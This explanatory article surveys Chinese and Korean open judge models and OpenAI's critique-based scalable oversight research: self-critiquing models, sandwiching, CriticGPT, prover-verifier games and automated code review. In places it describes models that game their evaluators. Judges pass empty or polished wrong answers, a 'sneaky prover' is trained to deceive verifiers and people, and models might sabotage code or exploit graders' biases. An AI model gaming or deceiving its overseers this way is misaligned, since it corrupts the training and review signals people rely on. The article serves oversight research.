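# Chinese open judge and critic models and Western critique-based oversight research

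## What AI judges and critics are, and what scalable oversight asks of them

An AI judge is a language model that grades another language model's output, and an AI critic is one that describes the flaws it finds in that output. In 2022, the American company OpenAI published research on critics meant to help human evaluators. A year later, the Generative AI Research Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (GAIR) released Auto-J, an open judge for chat models. A group in South Korea released another open judge, Prometheus, that same year, and many more have followed.

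There are two main reasons to want a judge or critic model. The first is that human graders are slow and expensive, so a model that grades nearly as well for a fraction of the price is worth having even if it does nothing else. The second, more ambitious reason is that people can't reliably grade some of what the best models produce, and will need help from other models to do it. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. The same judge can seem to serve either purpose. Judges can also supply the rewards in a training run, which can serve both.

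"Chinese" and "Western" can only describe the institutions that led a project, because the collaborations often cross borders. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which presented Auto-J, came from institutions in Shanghai, Hong Kong, New York and elsewhere. So did *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), GAIR's study of how to grade critiques, whose first author was at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. "Western" is a poor description of Prometheus. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built *Prometheus* mainly at the Korean university KAIST and the Korean internet company NAVER, with co-authors at the University of Washington and MIT. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built *Prometheus 2* at KAIST and LG AI Research with several American institutions.

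### Why training depends on people who can grade

Developers train many chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They usually fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores two points higher than B, for example, the probability that a person prefers A is 88%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model towards answers with higher scores.

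The quality of those first picks affects every later stage of training. If graders keep missing a certain kind of mistake, the reward model learns not to penalize it, and training doesn't discourage the chat model from making it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI warn that careless checking might even teach a model to produce work that looks good but is systematically flawed in ways that exploit the graders' biases.

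### Judges, critics and reward models

Suppose someone asks a chat model for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and gets this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function is short, runs, and is correct for every list with an odd number of entries. For an even number, the median is the average of the two middle values, but this function returns the upper one, so `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` gives 3 instead of 2.5. A grader who tests it only on `[3, 1, 2]` will see the correct answer, 2, and miss the error.

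A judge returns a verdict on the function. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate answer and R is the result, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. Judging is pointwise when there is one candidate, and a judge that overlooks the bug might give the median function 9 out of 10. It is pairwise when there are two, and the judge should pick a second function that averages the two middle values over the original. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists a reference-guided format, in which the judge gets a correct answer to compare against. This helps with factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

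Prometheus 2 gives the judge more information. Kim and colleagues write the task as (i, r, a, e) ↦ (v, s), where the judge takes an instruction i, a response r, a reference answer a and evaluation criteria e, and returns written feedback v followed by a score s from 1 to 5. For the buggy function, the reference answer would be a correct median function, so the judge would only need to detect that the two programs behave differently, not work out what a median is. This helps a lot, but it requires someone to already have the right answer.

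A critic returns a critique, a text that points out specific flaws. A good critique of the median function might read: "Wrong for lists of even length. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5." A bad one might read "Fails on negative numbers," which is false. Neither needs a score, and a reader can test either claim by running one line of code.

A scalar reward model, the kind in the RLHF recipe above, returns only a number, such as 1.7, which doesn't show whether the score reflects the problem with even-length lists. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning or critique before giving its score or verdict, so a reader can dispute the reasoning. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) describes one way to train such a model from ordinary preference data. The model writes many judgments of the same two answers. Judgments that match the recorded preference count as right and the others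 as wrong, and the model then trains on pairs of right and wrong judgments.

In practice the names overlap, and which one a model gets depends mostly on how it is used. Li and colleagues tested Auto-J as a judge but also noted its potential as a generative reward model, and Kim and colleagues suggested that Prometheus could serve as a "universal reward model".

Meta-evaluation means measuring how good an evaluator is, or how good one of its critiques is. This is easy for the median function, because running the code on a few lists shows that it is wrong and that the judge that gave it 9 was mistaken. A legal memo has no code to run, so judges are usually compared with human experts. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of professional tasks with grading criteria written by experts, several models and two experts marked whether responses met each criterion on 101 tasks. *PRBench* measured their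 agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.603 with the experts, who reached 0.589 with each other. A score of about 0.6 looks mediocre, but it was as good as could be expected given how often the experts themselves disagreed. *PRBench* then chose o4-mini over an equally good judge because it cost less to query, a sensible reason but one unrelated to supervising models that people can't check.

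### Two meanings of scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists it as one of five practical research problems. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want it to maximise something like how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Inspecting every training example that way would take too long, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then pass the check without achieving the real goal, for instance by hiding a mess under the rug.

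Amodei and colleagues also describe the problem more formally, as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance counts on all of them. Someone could work out the right reward for any attempt, but doing so every time would take too many resources. One remedy they suggest is to combine a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect stand-in. An AI judge that takes few resources to run fits the role of stand-in fairly well.

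Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), most of them at the American AI company Anthropic, put the emphasis instead on models that have knowledge their supervisors lack and models that intentionally mislead. A few more hours of inspection might not help with either. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance.

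A judge that copies a stronger model's verdicts can make progress on the 2016 problem without making any on the 2022 one. The two are easy to confuse because the word "scalable" is used for both. The subtitle of *JudgeLM* (2023), which introduced an open judge trained on the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4, calls fine-tuned models "scalable judges", and Kim and colleagues describe grading by language model as "scalable and cheap" in the Prometheus 2 paper. Both papers use the word to mean more grading for the same money, so its appearance in an abstract is weak evidence that the researchers were thinking about models that exceed human abilities.

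### When checking is easier than producing

Hopes for AI critics rest on the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues need a slightly different premise, that checking the critic's help is easier than evaluating the original task without it. Their example is that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. For instance, many people wouldn't think to test the median function on a list of even length, but anyone who reads the critique can do so in seconds.

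The premise holds about as clearly as it can in 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that the OpenAI team used as one of its test tasks. The puzzle is a long formula made of clauses with three terms each, and the solver must set every variable to true or false so that every clause is true. With 100 variables, there are more than 10³⁰ possible settings. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the formula. Checking a critique takes less work, because the critic only has to name one clause that fails. If the clause is "a, or not b, or c", and the proposed solution makes a false, b true and c false, the reader can confirm that the clause fails by looking up three values, no matter how clever or dishonest the critic is.

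Checking answers to open-ended factual questions can mislead people, even when they have far more ways to check than the 3-SAT reader has. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could research its claims online. One group also got structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. After doing their research, people in both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another study in the same paper, participants who read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model did better when the model was wrong, but the method gave no overall advantage.

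The difference seems to depend on whether the checker can settle the question completely. A failed clause or a wrong output is decisive, whereas a web page may only half support a plausible answer, and people tend to read that as support. A lot of real work is closer to the web page case, including software longer than a few lines. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), from a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a "verification gap" in which users ask for a program in plain language, a model builds it, and the result is too complex for them to validate efficiently.

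### Sandwiching

Properly testing an oversight method seems to require a model that its overseers can't check, but then nobody can tell whether the method worked. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than experts. The non-experts attempt the task with the model's help, and the experts take no part until they mark the result.

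Bowman and colleagues ran a small trial of the idea. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI. Five answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which is drawn largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other five answered comprehension questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Each group answered 100 questions in conversation with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, trained with RLHF to be helpful, and then 100 different questions alone. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

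| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the "best of 20" row, the model wrote twenty chains of reasoning and a reward model chose which one to base the answer on. People working with the model beat that result by about ten percentage points on both tasks. Judging by their notes, they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic, to restart the conversation and ask again, and to ask for a quotation from the story that they could look up.

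These results need to be read with caution, for reasons the researchers mostly list themselves. They dropped one participant from each group for scoring too high without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), because a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. The help made people more confident as well as more accurate, with average confidence on MMLU rising from 54% to 80%. On the 84 exam questions where the pooled vote was as confident as the scale allowed, the pooled answer was right only 81% of the time.

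Recchia and colleagues later raised a more damaging objection. They reanalyzed the data and found that, on MMLU, assisted participants were significantly less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. That would be surprising if the gain came from cross-examining the model. At least part of it could instead come from a simpler strategy, in which participants answer the questions they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. This strategy lets a person and a model with different knowledge do better together than either would alone, without any oversight, and the advantage shrinks as models come to know everything the person knows. The trial still shows that researchers can run sandwiching experiments, but it is much weaker evidence that people can supervise a model by talking to it.

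Sandwiching has since moved to harder tasks, with some loss of realism. Zhou and colleagues tested whether non-experts could steer a model towards a professional specification for a website. Their system breaks the job into a tree of small multiple-choice and ranking questions, and they scored each finished document by the share of the intended requirements it met. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.359 in free conversation to 0.554, the 54% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. But free conversation was an unusually weak comparison for that model. Google's own coding tool, which asked the user nothing, scored 0.464, and the gain over that is 19%. In the main experiment, one language model played the non-expert and another took the expert's role of marking the documents. The researchers also compared their simulated user with real ones and ran smaller trials with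 people.

### Four questions for any evaluator

A paper's title and stated aims are poor guides to whether it describes a tool for oversight or a cheap way to measure models, so a few questions help tell the two apart.

- **Who uses the output?** A person deciding whether to accept a piece of code needs reasons that they can check. A leaderboard needs averages that come out in the right order, and can live with many individual mistakes if they fall evenly on all the models. A training run is the least forgiving user, because the model in training will drift towards whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards.
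- **Where does the correct answer come from?** If it comes from a stronger model, the evaluator inherits that model's blind spots, and the test can't reveal them. Experts are better but expensive, and they disagree. An answer key works where one exists. A planted flaw is attractive because the researcher knows it is there even if no grader would have found it, though planted bugs may not resemble the ones models make by themselves.
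- **Is the judged model stronger than the evaluator, or than the person it helps?** Grading weaker models is like marking homework. Oversight is about the opposite direction, which is why some researchers study debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.
- **Does the evaluation hold up once someone trains a model against it?** Good agreement with human graders on ordinary answers is no guarantee, since *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that even strong commercial models, acting as judges, sometimes pass answers with no content at all.

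Few real systems will get the oversight answer to all four questions, and a system that doesn't get it on any of them may still be very useful. The questions help most when a result sounds impressive and could belong to either project.

### A judge that agrees with GPT-4 97% of the time

A small open judge that reached the same verdict as GPT-4 on 97% of answer pairs would agree with GPT-4 as often as GPT-4 agreed with itself in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). That paper helped establish the use of GPT-4 as a grader. It compared GPT-4's verdicts when it saw two answers side by side with its verdicts when it scored each answer separately, leaving out ties. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

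If the imaginary judge disagrees with GPT-4 on 3% of two-way verdicts, and GPT-4 agrees with people on 85% of the same verdicts, then the judge agrees with people on between 82% and 88% of them. That makes it an excellent choice for people who run leaderboards, because it is about as good as hiring another person and far cheaper.

JudgeLM has a problem as an oversight tool because GPT-4 supplies its answer key. If GPT-4 overlooks the bug in the median function, a judge is marked right for overlooking it too and wrong for catching it. *JudgeLM* names two faults in GPT-4's judgments, a bias towards answers in a certain position and gaps in knowledge, and tries to correct for them by swapping the order of answers and supplying references. Those are sensible fixes for known biases, but they can't do much about mistakes that nobody has noticed.

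Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when the two models being compared were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A judge can therefore get much of its 97% from easy pairs. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), from the Harbin Institute of Technology, the search company Baidu and the Beijing Institute of Technology, tested judges on harder pairs in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. On JudgeLM's own test set, where GPT-4 had supplied the labels, the smallest JudgeLM model scored 82.4%, against 84.2% for a later version of GPT-4. They then used four sets of adversarial pairs, each with a correct answer and a wrong one that looks better on the surface. JudgeLM scored between 23% and 47%, which is worse than chance, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. The small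 judge had apparently learned what good answers tend to look like, and Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned it into a classifier for one task.

Training a model on rewards from such a judge would encourage polished wrong answers. The 97% figure would not reveal this problem, because it was measured on answers that nobody had optimised against the judge. The answers in JudgeLM's data also came from small open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which were much weaker than GPT-4, the teacher model.

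The imaginary judge might still be useful for oversight. Its written explanations might help a person see something they would have missed, but agreement with GPT-4 doesn't measure that. To find out, someone would have to give the explanations to people grading code with known bugs, including some that GPT-4 misses, and count how many more bugs they catch than people without the explanations.

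## OpenAI's critics for human evaluators

OpenAI has run two experiments similar to that one. In 2022, its researchers showed model-written critiques to people who were looking for flaws in summaries, including some planted on purpose. In 2024, they ran a similar experiment with bugs in code.

### One model for answering and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues trained a single language model to do several tasks. It answers questions about a text, predicts whether a person could find a flaw in an answer (which the researchers call critiqueability), and writes critiques of answers. It also predicts whether a person would find a critique valid and helpful, and rewrites answers with or without a critique. The model learned by plain imitation, predicting what contractors wrote when they did each task by hand.

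Most of these tasks require an earlier model's output, so the contractors worked in rounds. They first wrote answers. A model trained on those answers then produced new ones for them to critique and revise, and a later model produced critiques for them to judge. The final training set for the main task contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of critiques.

The researchers put everything into one model because a critic that shares a network with the answerer should have access to whatever information the answerer has about its own mistakes. A separate, weaker critic might miss a flaw simply because it was less capable.

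The main task was topic-based summarization, which means summarizing the parts of a passage about a given topic. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. In one example, the model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in *Minecraft*.

### Whether critiques help people find flaws

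In the main experiment, contractors got a summary and a passage several pages long, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. In half of the reviews they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's prediction of how helpful each would be. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but edited only 15% of those they adopted. The summaries came from the model, a person trying to write a good one, and the same person trying to write one with a serious flaw that was hard to spot.

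Evaluators who were shown model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same total time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but evaluators also found more major and critical ones.

Counting flaws is a weak test, because someone who sees eight plausible complaints may accept a few bad ones. The misleading summaries avoid this problem, since the person who planted the flaw knows what it is. One such summary had soldiers taking away a character's mother, and the model's critique correctly identified the father as the person taken. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports that critiques raised the rate at which people found the planted flaw from 27% to 45%,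 so assisted readers still missed more than half. Saunders and colleagues describe the increase as 50%, although 45 is two-thirds more than 27. Each figure has an error of about five points, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The writers of the misleading summaries also checked the other critiques and judged 71% of those from assisted readers valid, against 73% of those from unassisted readers. The extra critiques were therefore about as good as the ones people found alone.

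The paper's strong result is about listing flaws, and its evidence on comparing answers, which is what RLHF usually asks people to do, is inconclusive. The appendix reports that the researchers first tried to help people with comparisons for this reason. They used the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the correct answer and checked whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people did, but those written by the model produced a small improvement that was within the noise. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

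A former colleague of the team made a similar assessment in an Alignment Forum post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The post calls the work "a promising sign of life" and probably the best published example of its kind, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach can align models in practice. The task was also easy, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The model was no better at it than they were.

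### Larger models and their own mistakes

Critics are only useful for oversight if they improve as fast as the models they criticise. Larger models wrote better summaries, which made the remaining flaws harder to find. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models, and in over 30% of those from the best. Even so, people rated larger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful more often than smaller models' self-critiques. The models' ability to critique was improving faster than their ability to write answers that are hard to criticise.

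Saunders and colleagues were cautious about this trend because it was less clear on their synthetic tasks, such as addition and 3-SAT, and they didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning. The second doubt matters a lot because training a model to please graders might give it an incentive to hide its mistakes, while imitation gives it no particular incentive to do so. Their best model's critiques were also still much less helpful than human-written ones.

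The team also tested whether critiques help when no person is involved. Large models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries, but this worked better than simply asking for an improved summary only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the most promising one. Writing eight revisions without critiques and picking the best may have worked even better.

### The gap between detecting a flaw and stating it

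A model might detect that an answer is bad without being able to tell a person why. Suppose it correctly gives the median function from earlier a high probability of being flawed, but writes "Fails on negative numbers" when asked for a critique. A person tests that claim, finds it false, and accepts the flawed function.

To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compare three abilities on one scale. They use best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one an evaluator rates best, mostly with N set to 2.

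- **Generation (G)** is the average quality of one sampled answer.
- **Discrimination (D)** is the quality of the answer that the model itself rates as least likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique (C)** is the quality of the answer that comes off best after the model critiques each one and a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are.

One way to score quality is the rate at which the selected answer beats an ordinary sample from the same model, which makes G 50% by definition. A perfect selector scores at most 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% when N is 2. In that case, the better answer is the ordinary sample itself half the time, which counts as a tie worth ½, and it beats that sample the other half. The critique-discrimination (CD) gap is D − C, the GD gap is D − G, and the GC gap is C − G.

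On summaries, the CD gap was positive and stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models got better at critiquing, but they came no closer to stating everything that their own ratings picked up. On the synthetic tasks, the gap was positive for 3-SAT and negative for addition and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Negative gaps are possible partly because C has an unfair advantage over D, in that the model can guess at flaws and let the person throw out the wrong guesses. Showing the person eight critiques per summary narrowed the gap but didn't seem to close it.

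The CD gap matters because training can't discourage flaws that graders miss, and a critic that can't explain a flaw won't help them notice it. If the gap were closed, the model could show a person what is wrong with any answer it can tell is bad. OpenAI's announcement describes the gap as a sign of problems that models "can't or don't articulate". The experiment doesn't show whether models can't articulate these problems or just don't, and the two call for different remedies.

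The gap may also overstate models' ability to detect flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator could associate a contractor's writing style with bad answers without detecting any particular mistake, and no critique could usefully express that association.

According to the paper, developers shouldn't skip the critique and train on the discriminator's score, because a discriminator learns from human labels and can't learn to flag a security hole that no labeller knows about. A critic might describe the hole in a way that a labeller can confirm, even if the labeller would never have found it.

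### Planting bugs for CriticGPT

The 2024 project moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing code, and from imitation to RLHF. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, which is based on GPT-4, to review Python code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. CriticGPT quotes parts of an answer and comments on each one.

One request asked for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass. For example, `/safedir_old` also starts with `/safedir`. But CriticGPT also warned that opening the file in read mode could create vulnerabilities, which overstates a minor point. A useful critic has to catch many real problems without adding too many exaggerated warnings.

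For most of the training data, a contractor took an answer from ChatGPT, inserted one or more subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the code and tried to ensure the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

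Tampering, in which contractors plant bugs in code, makes human ratings more reliable for training critics. Someone comparing two critiques of unfamiliar code may not know whether an obscure complaint is true, or whether both critiques missed something serious, and may prefer the better-written one. Many answers also have no serious bug to find. A contractor who planted a bug knows exactly what a good critique should mention. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a planted bug.

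Critics trained without tampered code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. To save money, McAleese and colleagues measured this with GPT-4 as the judge instead of human raters.

### From ratings to a trained critic

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others.

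The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic on that model's scores using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This is the usual RLHF method, except that the model learns to write critiques.

The resulting critic's comments were correct more often than ChatGPT's, but it made fewer of them, and on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. The team addressed this with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that runs when the critic is used and needs no further training.

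1. The system forces the critic to begin by quoting part of the answer, and samples four ways of continuing.
2. It scores the four critiques with the reward model and keeps the best two.
3. It forces each of those two to quote another part of the answer, samples four continuations of each, and again keeps the best two.
4. It repeats step 3 until it has done four rounds of sampling in all, then selects one critique from everything it has generated.

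The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of 28. The paper gives the general count as n × [k × (d − 1) + 1], where n is the number of samples (here 4), k the number kept (2) and d the number of rounds (4).

The system selects the critique with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a short critique scores 2.0 with two quotes and a longer one scores 1.4 with five. With a length modifier of 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, at 2.2 to 1.9, but with a modifier of 0.3 the longer one does, at 2.9 to 2.6. Raising the modifier catches more real bugs but also produces more false or trivial complaints, so OpenAI can adjust the balance without training another critic. McAleese and colleagues compare this trade-off to precision and recall, which GAIR's MetaCritique measures for individual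 critiques. They don't know which balance would be best for RLHF, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection for each setting.

### What the CriticGPT numbers compare

Several of the paper's main results come from different sets of code. "Natural" bugs are mistakes ChatGPT made that a contractor had already caught during ordinary labelling. "Inserted" bugs were added deliberately, and are more severe on average and harder to find.

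| Comparison of critiques | Bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | Natural | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person | Natural | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| Models against a person | Inserted | Over 80% |

The paper's abstract reports 63% against human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports 63% against ChatGPT's. The near-identical figures in the first and third rows explain this apparent discrepancy.

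The human reviewers were a reasonable but not elite comparison group. They came from the pool of contractors who label ChatGPT's training data, reported a median of five years of Python experience, and could run the code. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant library.

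People had already found all the natural bugs and had created all the inserted ones, so neither set quite matches the mistakes that matter most for scalable oversight, which are those that models make by themselves and people miss.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT's result is more impressive because it was trained on code and most of these tasks didn't involve code.

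The 24% and 6% figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different groups of answers. The 24% group contains only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the figure reflects how well it picks out suspicious answers as well as how well it helps reviewers. Reviewers who had just read a confident critique may also have been too ready to agree with it. The result is still good evidence that human labels contain errors that a critic can reveal.

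OpenAI's team estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT at catching inserted bugs. Contractors recorded how often models of different sizes missed these bugs, with and without critic training, and the team extended the trend for the ordinary models. They call this extrapolation naive. It covers only CriticGPT without the search procedure, and only the kind of bug that made up most of its training data.

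The researchers also formed human-machine teams by pre-filling contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' reviews were much more thorough than those of people alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's, but contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, so the contractors mostly contributed by filtering out false alarms. At a given level of thoroughness, the teams made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone at any setting. Raters showed no clear preference for the teams' critiques over CriticGPT's. Compared with critiques by unassisted people, they preferred the teams' 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time.

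### The missing test, and a negative result

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train one coding model on labels from people who used critics and another on labels from people who didn't, then compare the two models. They didn't run it because it was too expensive. Instead, they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better labels and that better labels lead to a better model.

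They say the assumption could fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Unrelated mistakes by different graders partly cancel out in a large dataset. But if every grader reads critiques from the same model, which always flags one harmless habit and always misses one kind of security hole, the reward model will learn both errors. A critic could therefore help people catch more bugs and still make the training signal easier to exploit.

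The paper lists other limits. The code was short and in a single file, while real bugs can spread across many lines. Inserted bugs differ from the ones models make. The critics invented bugs less often than ChatGPT did, but the rate was still high.

An experiment in the appendix came closer to measuring what RLHF needs. The team took difficult programming-contest problems, for which a test suite determines whether a solution is correct, and sampled ChatGPT many times to get one passing and one failing solution to each. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they used many samples to find the solutions but only one to write each critique. They didn't test whether putting more effort into the critiques would have helped.

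This closely resembles the failed comparison experiment from 2022. In both projects, critiques clearly helped people find flaws, but there was little or no evidence that they helped people choose the better of two answers. Both critics were early and the contest problems were hard, so the results don't refute the approach. Still, OpenAI's published experiments provide much stronger evidence that critiques help people find bugs than that they improve preference labels.

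McAleese and colleagues also returned to the gap between discriminating and critiquing. They trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Here critics stated flaws that the discriminator had missed, whereas the 2022 concern was that models might detect flaws they couldn't state. The team concluded that a discriminator was a poor measure of everything a model knows, and left the gap to future work. Answering the 2022 question may require a better measure.

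### Training answers to be checkable

A critic helps someone check an answer without changing it. Developers can also train the answering model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems.

The researchers trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger "prover" to write solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did. A solution that fitted its role always earned more reward than one that didn't, and among those that fitted, more convincing solutions earned more. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the process.

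The CriticGPT paper suggested training models, rather than paying contractors, to plant subtle errors, and the sneaky prover does something similar in mathematics. Over the training rounds, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to detect, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The process that produces clear solutions therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

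A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to be clear, but people found its solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for clarity a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. It reports clearer solutions without a loss of accuracy, but leaves precise measurement with human readers to future work.

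Training both roles in the OpenAI game requires problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. The hope is that what the models learn on these problems will carry over to problems that nobody can mark. The mathematics experiment is encouraging because it shows transfer from a small verifier to people, but it doesn't test transfer to problems without known answers.

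### From CriticGPT to automatic code review

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) announced new versions of the company's coding tools, including GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically to review code as well as write it. OpenAI reported that experienced engineers compared review comments on recent changes to open-source projects and judged GPT-5-Codex's comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

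*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) credits CriticGPT with shaping the team's methods, but says it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had earlier designed CriticGPT's search procedure. CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer, while the new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. Both abilities helped GPT-5 find more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further.

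The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that engineers ignore a noisy reviewer. They want comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 10 − 7.5 = 12.5 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 10.5 = −2.5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out, and a comment breaks even when it has a one in three chance of being right.

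That policy is sensible for everyday bugs. But catching code that a model had deliberately sabotaged could prevent thousands of times more harm, so even comments that are very unlikely to be right would be worth investigating. The reviewer therefore needs different settings for the two jobs, and Trębacz and colleagues let users adjust the balance.

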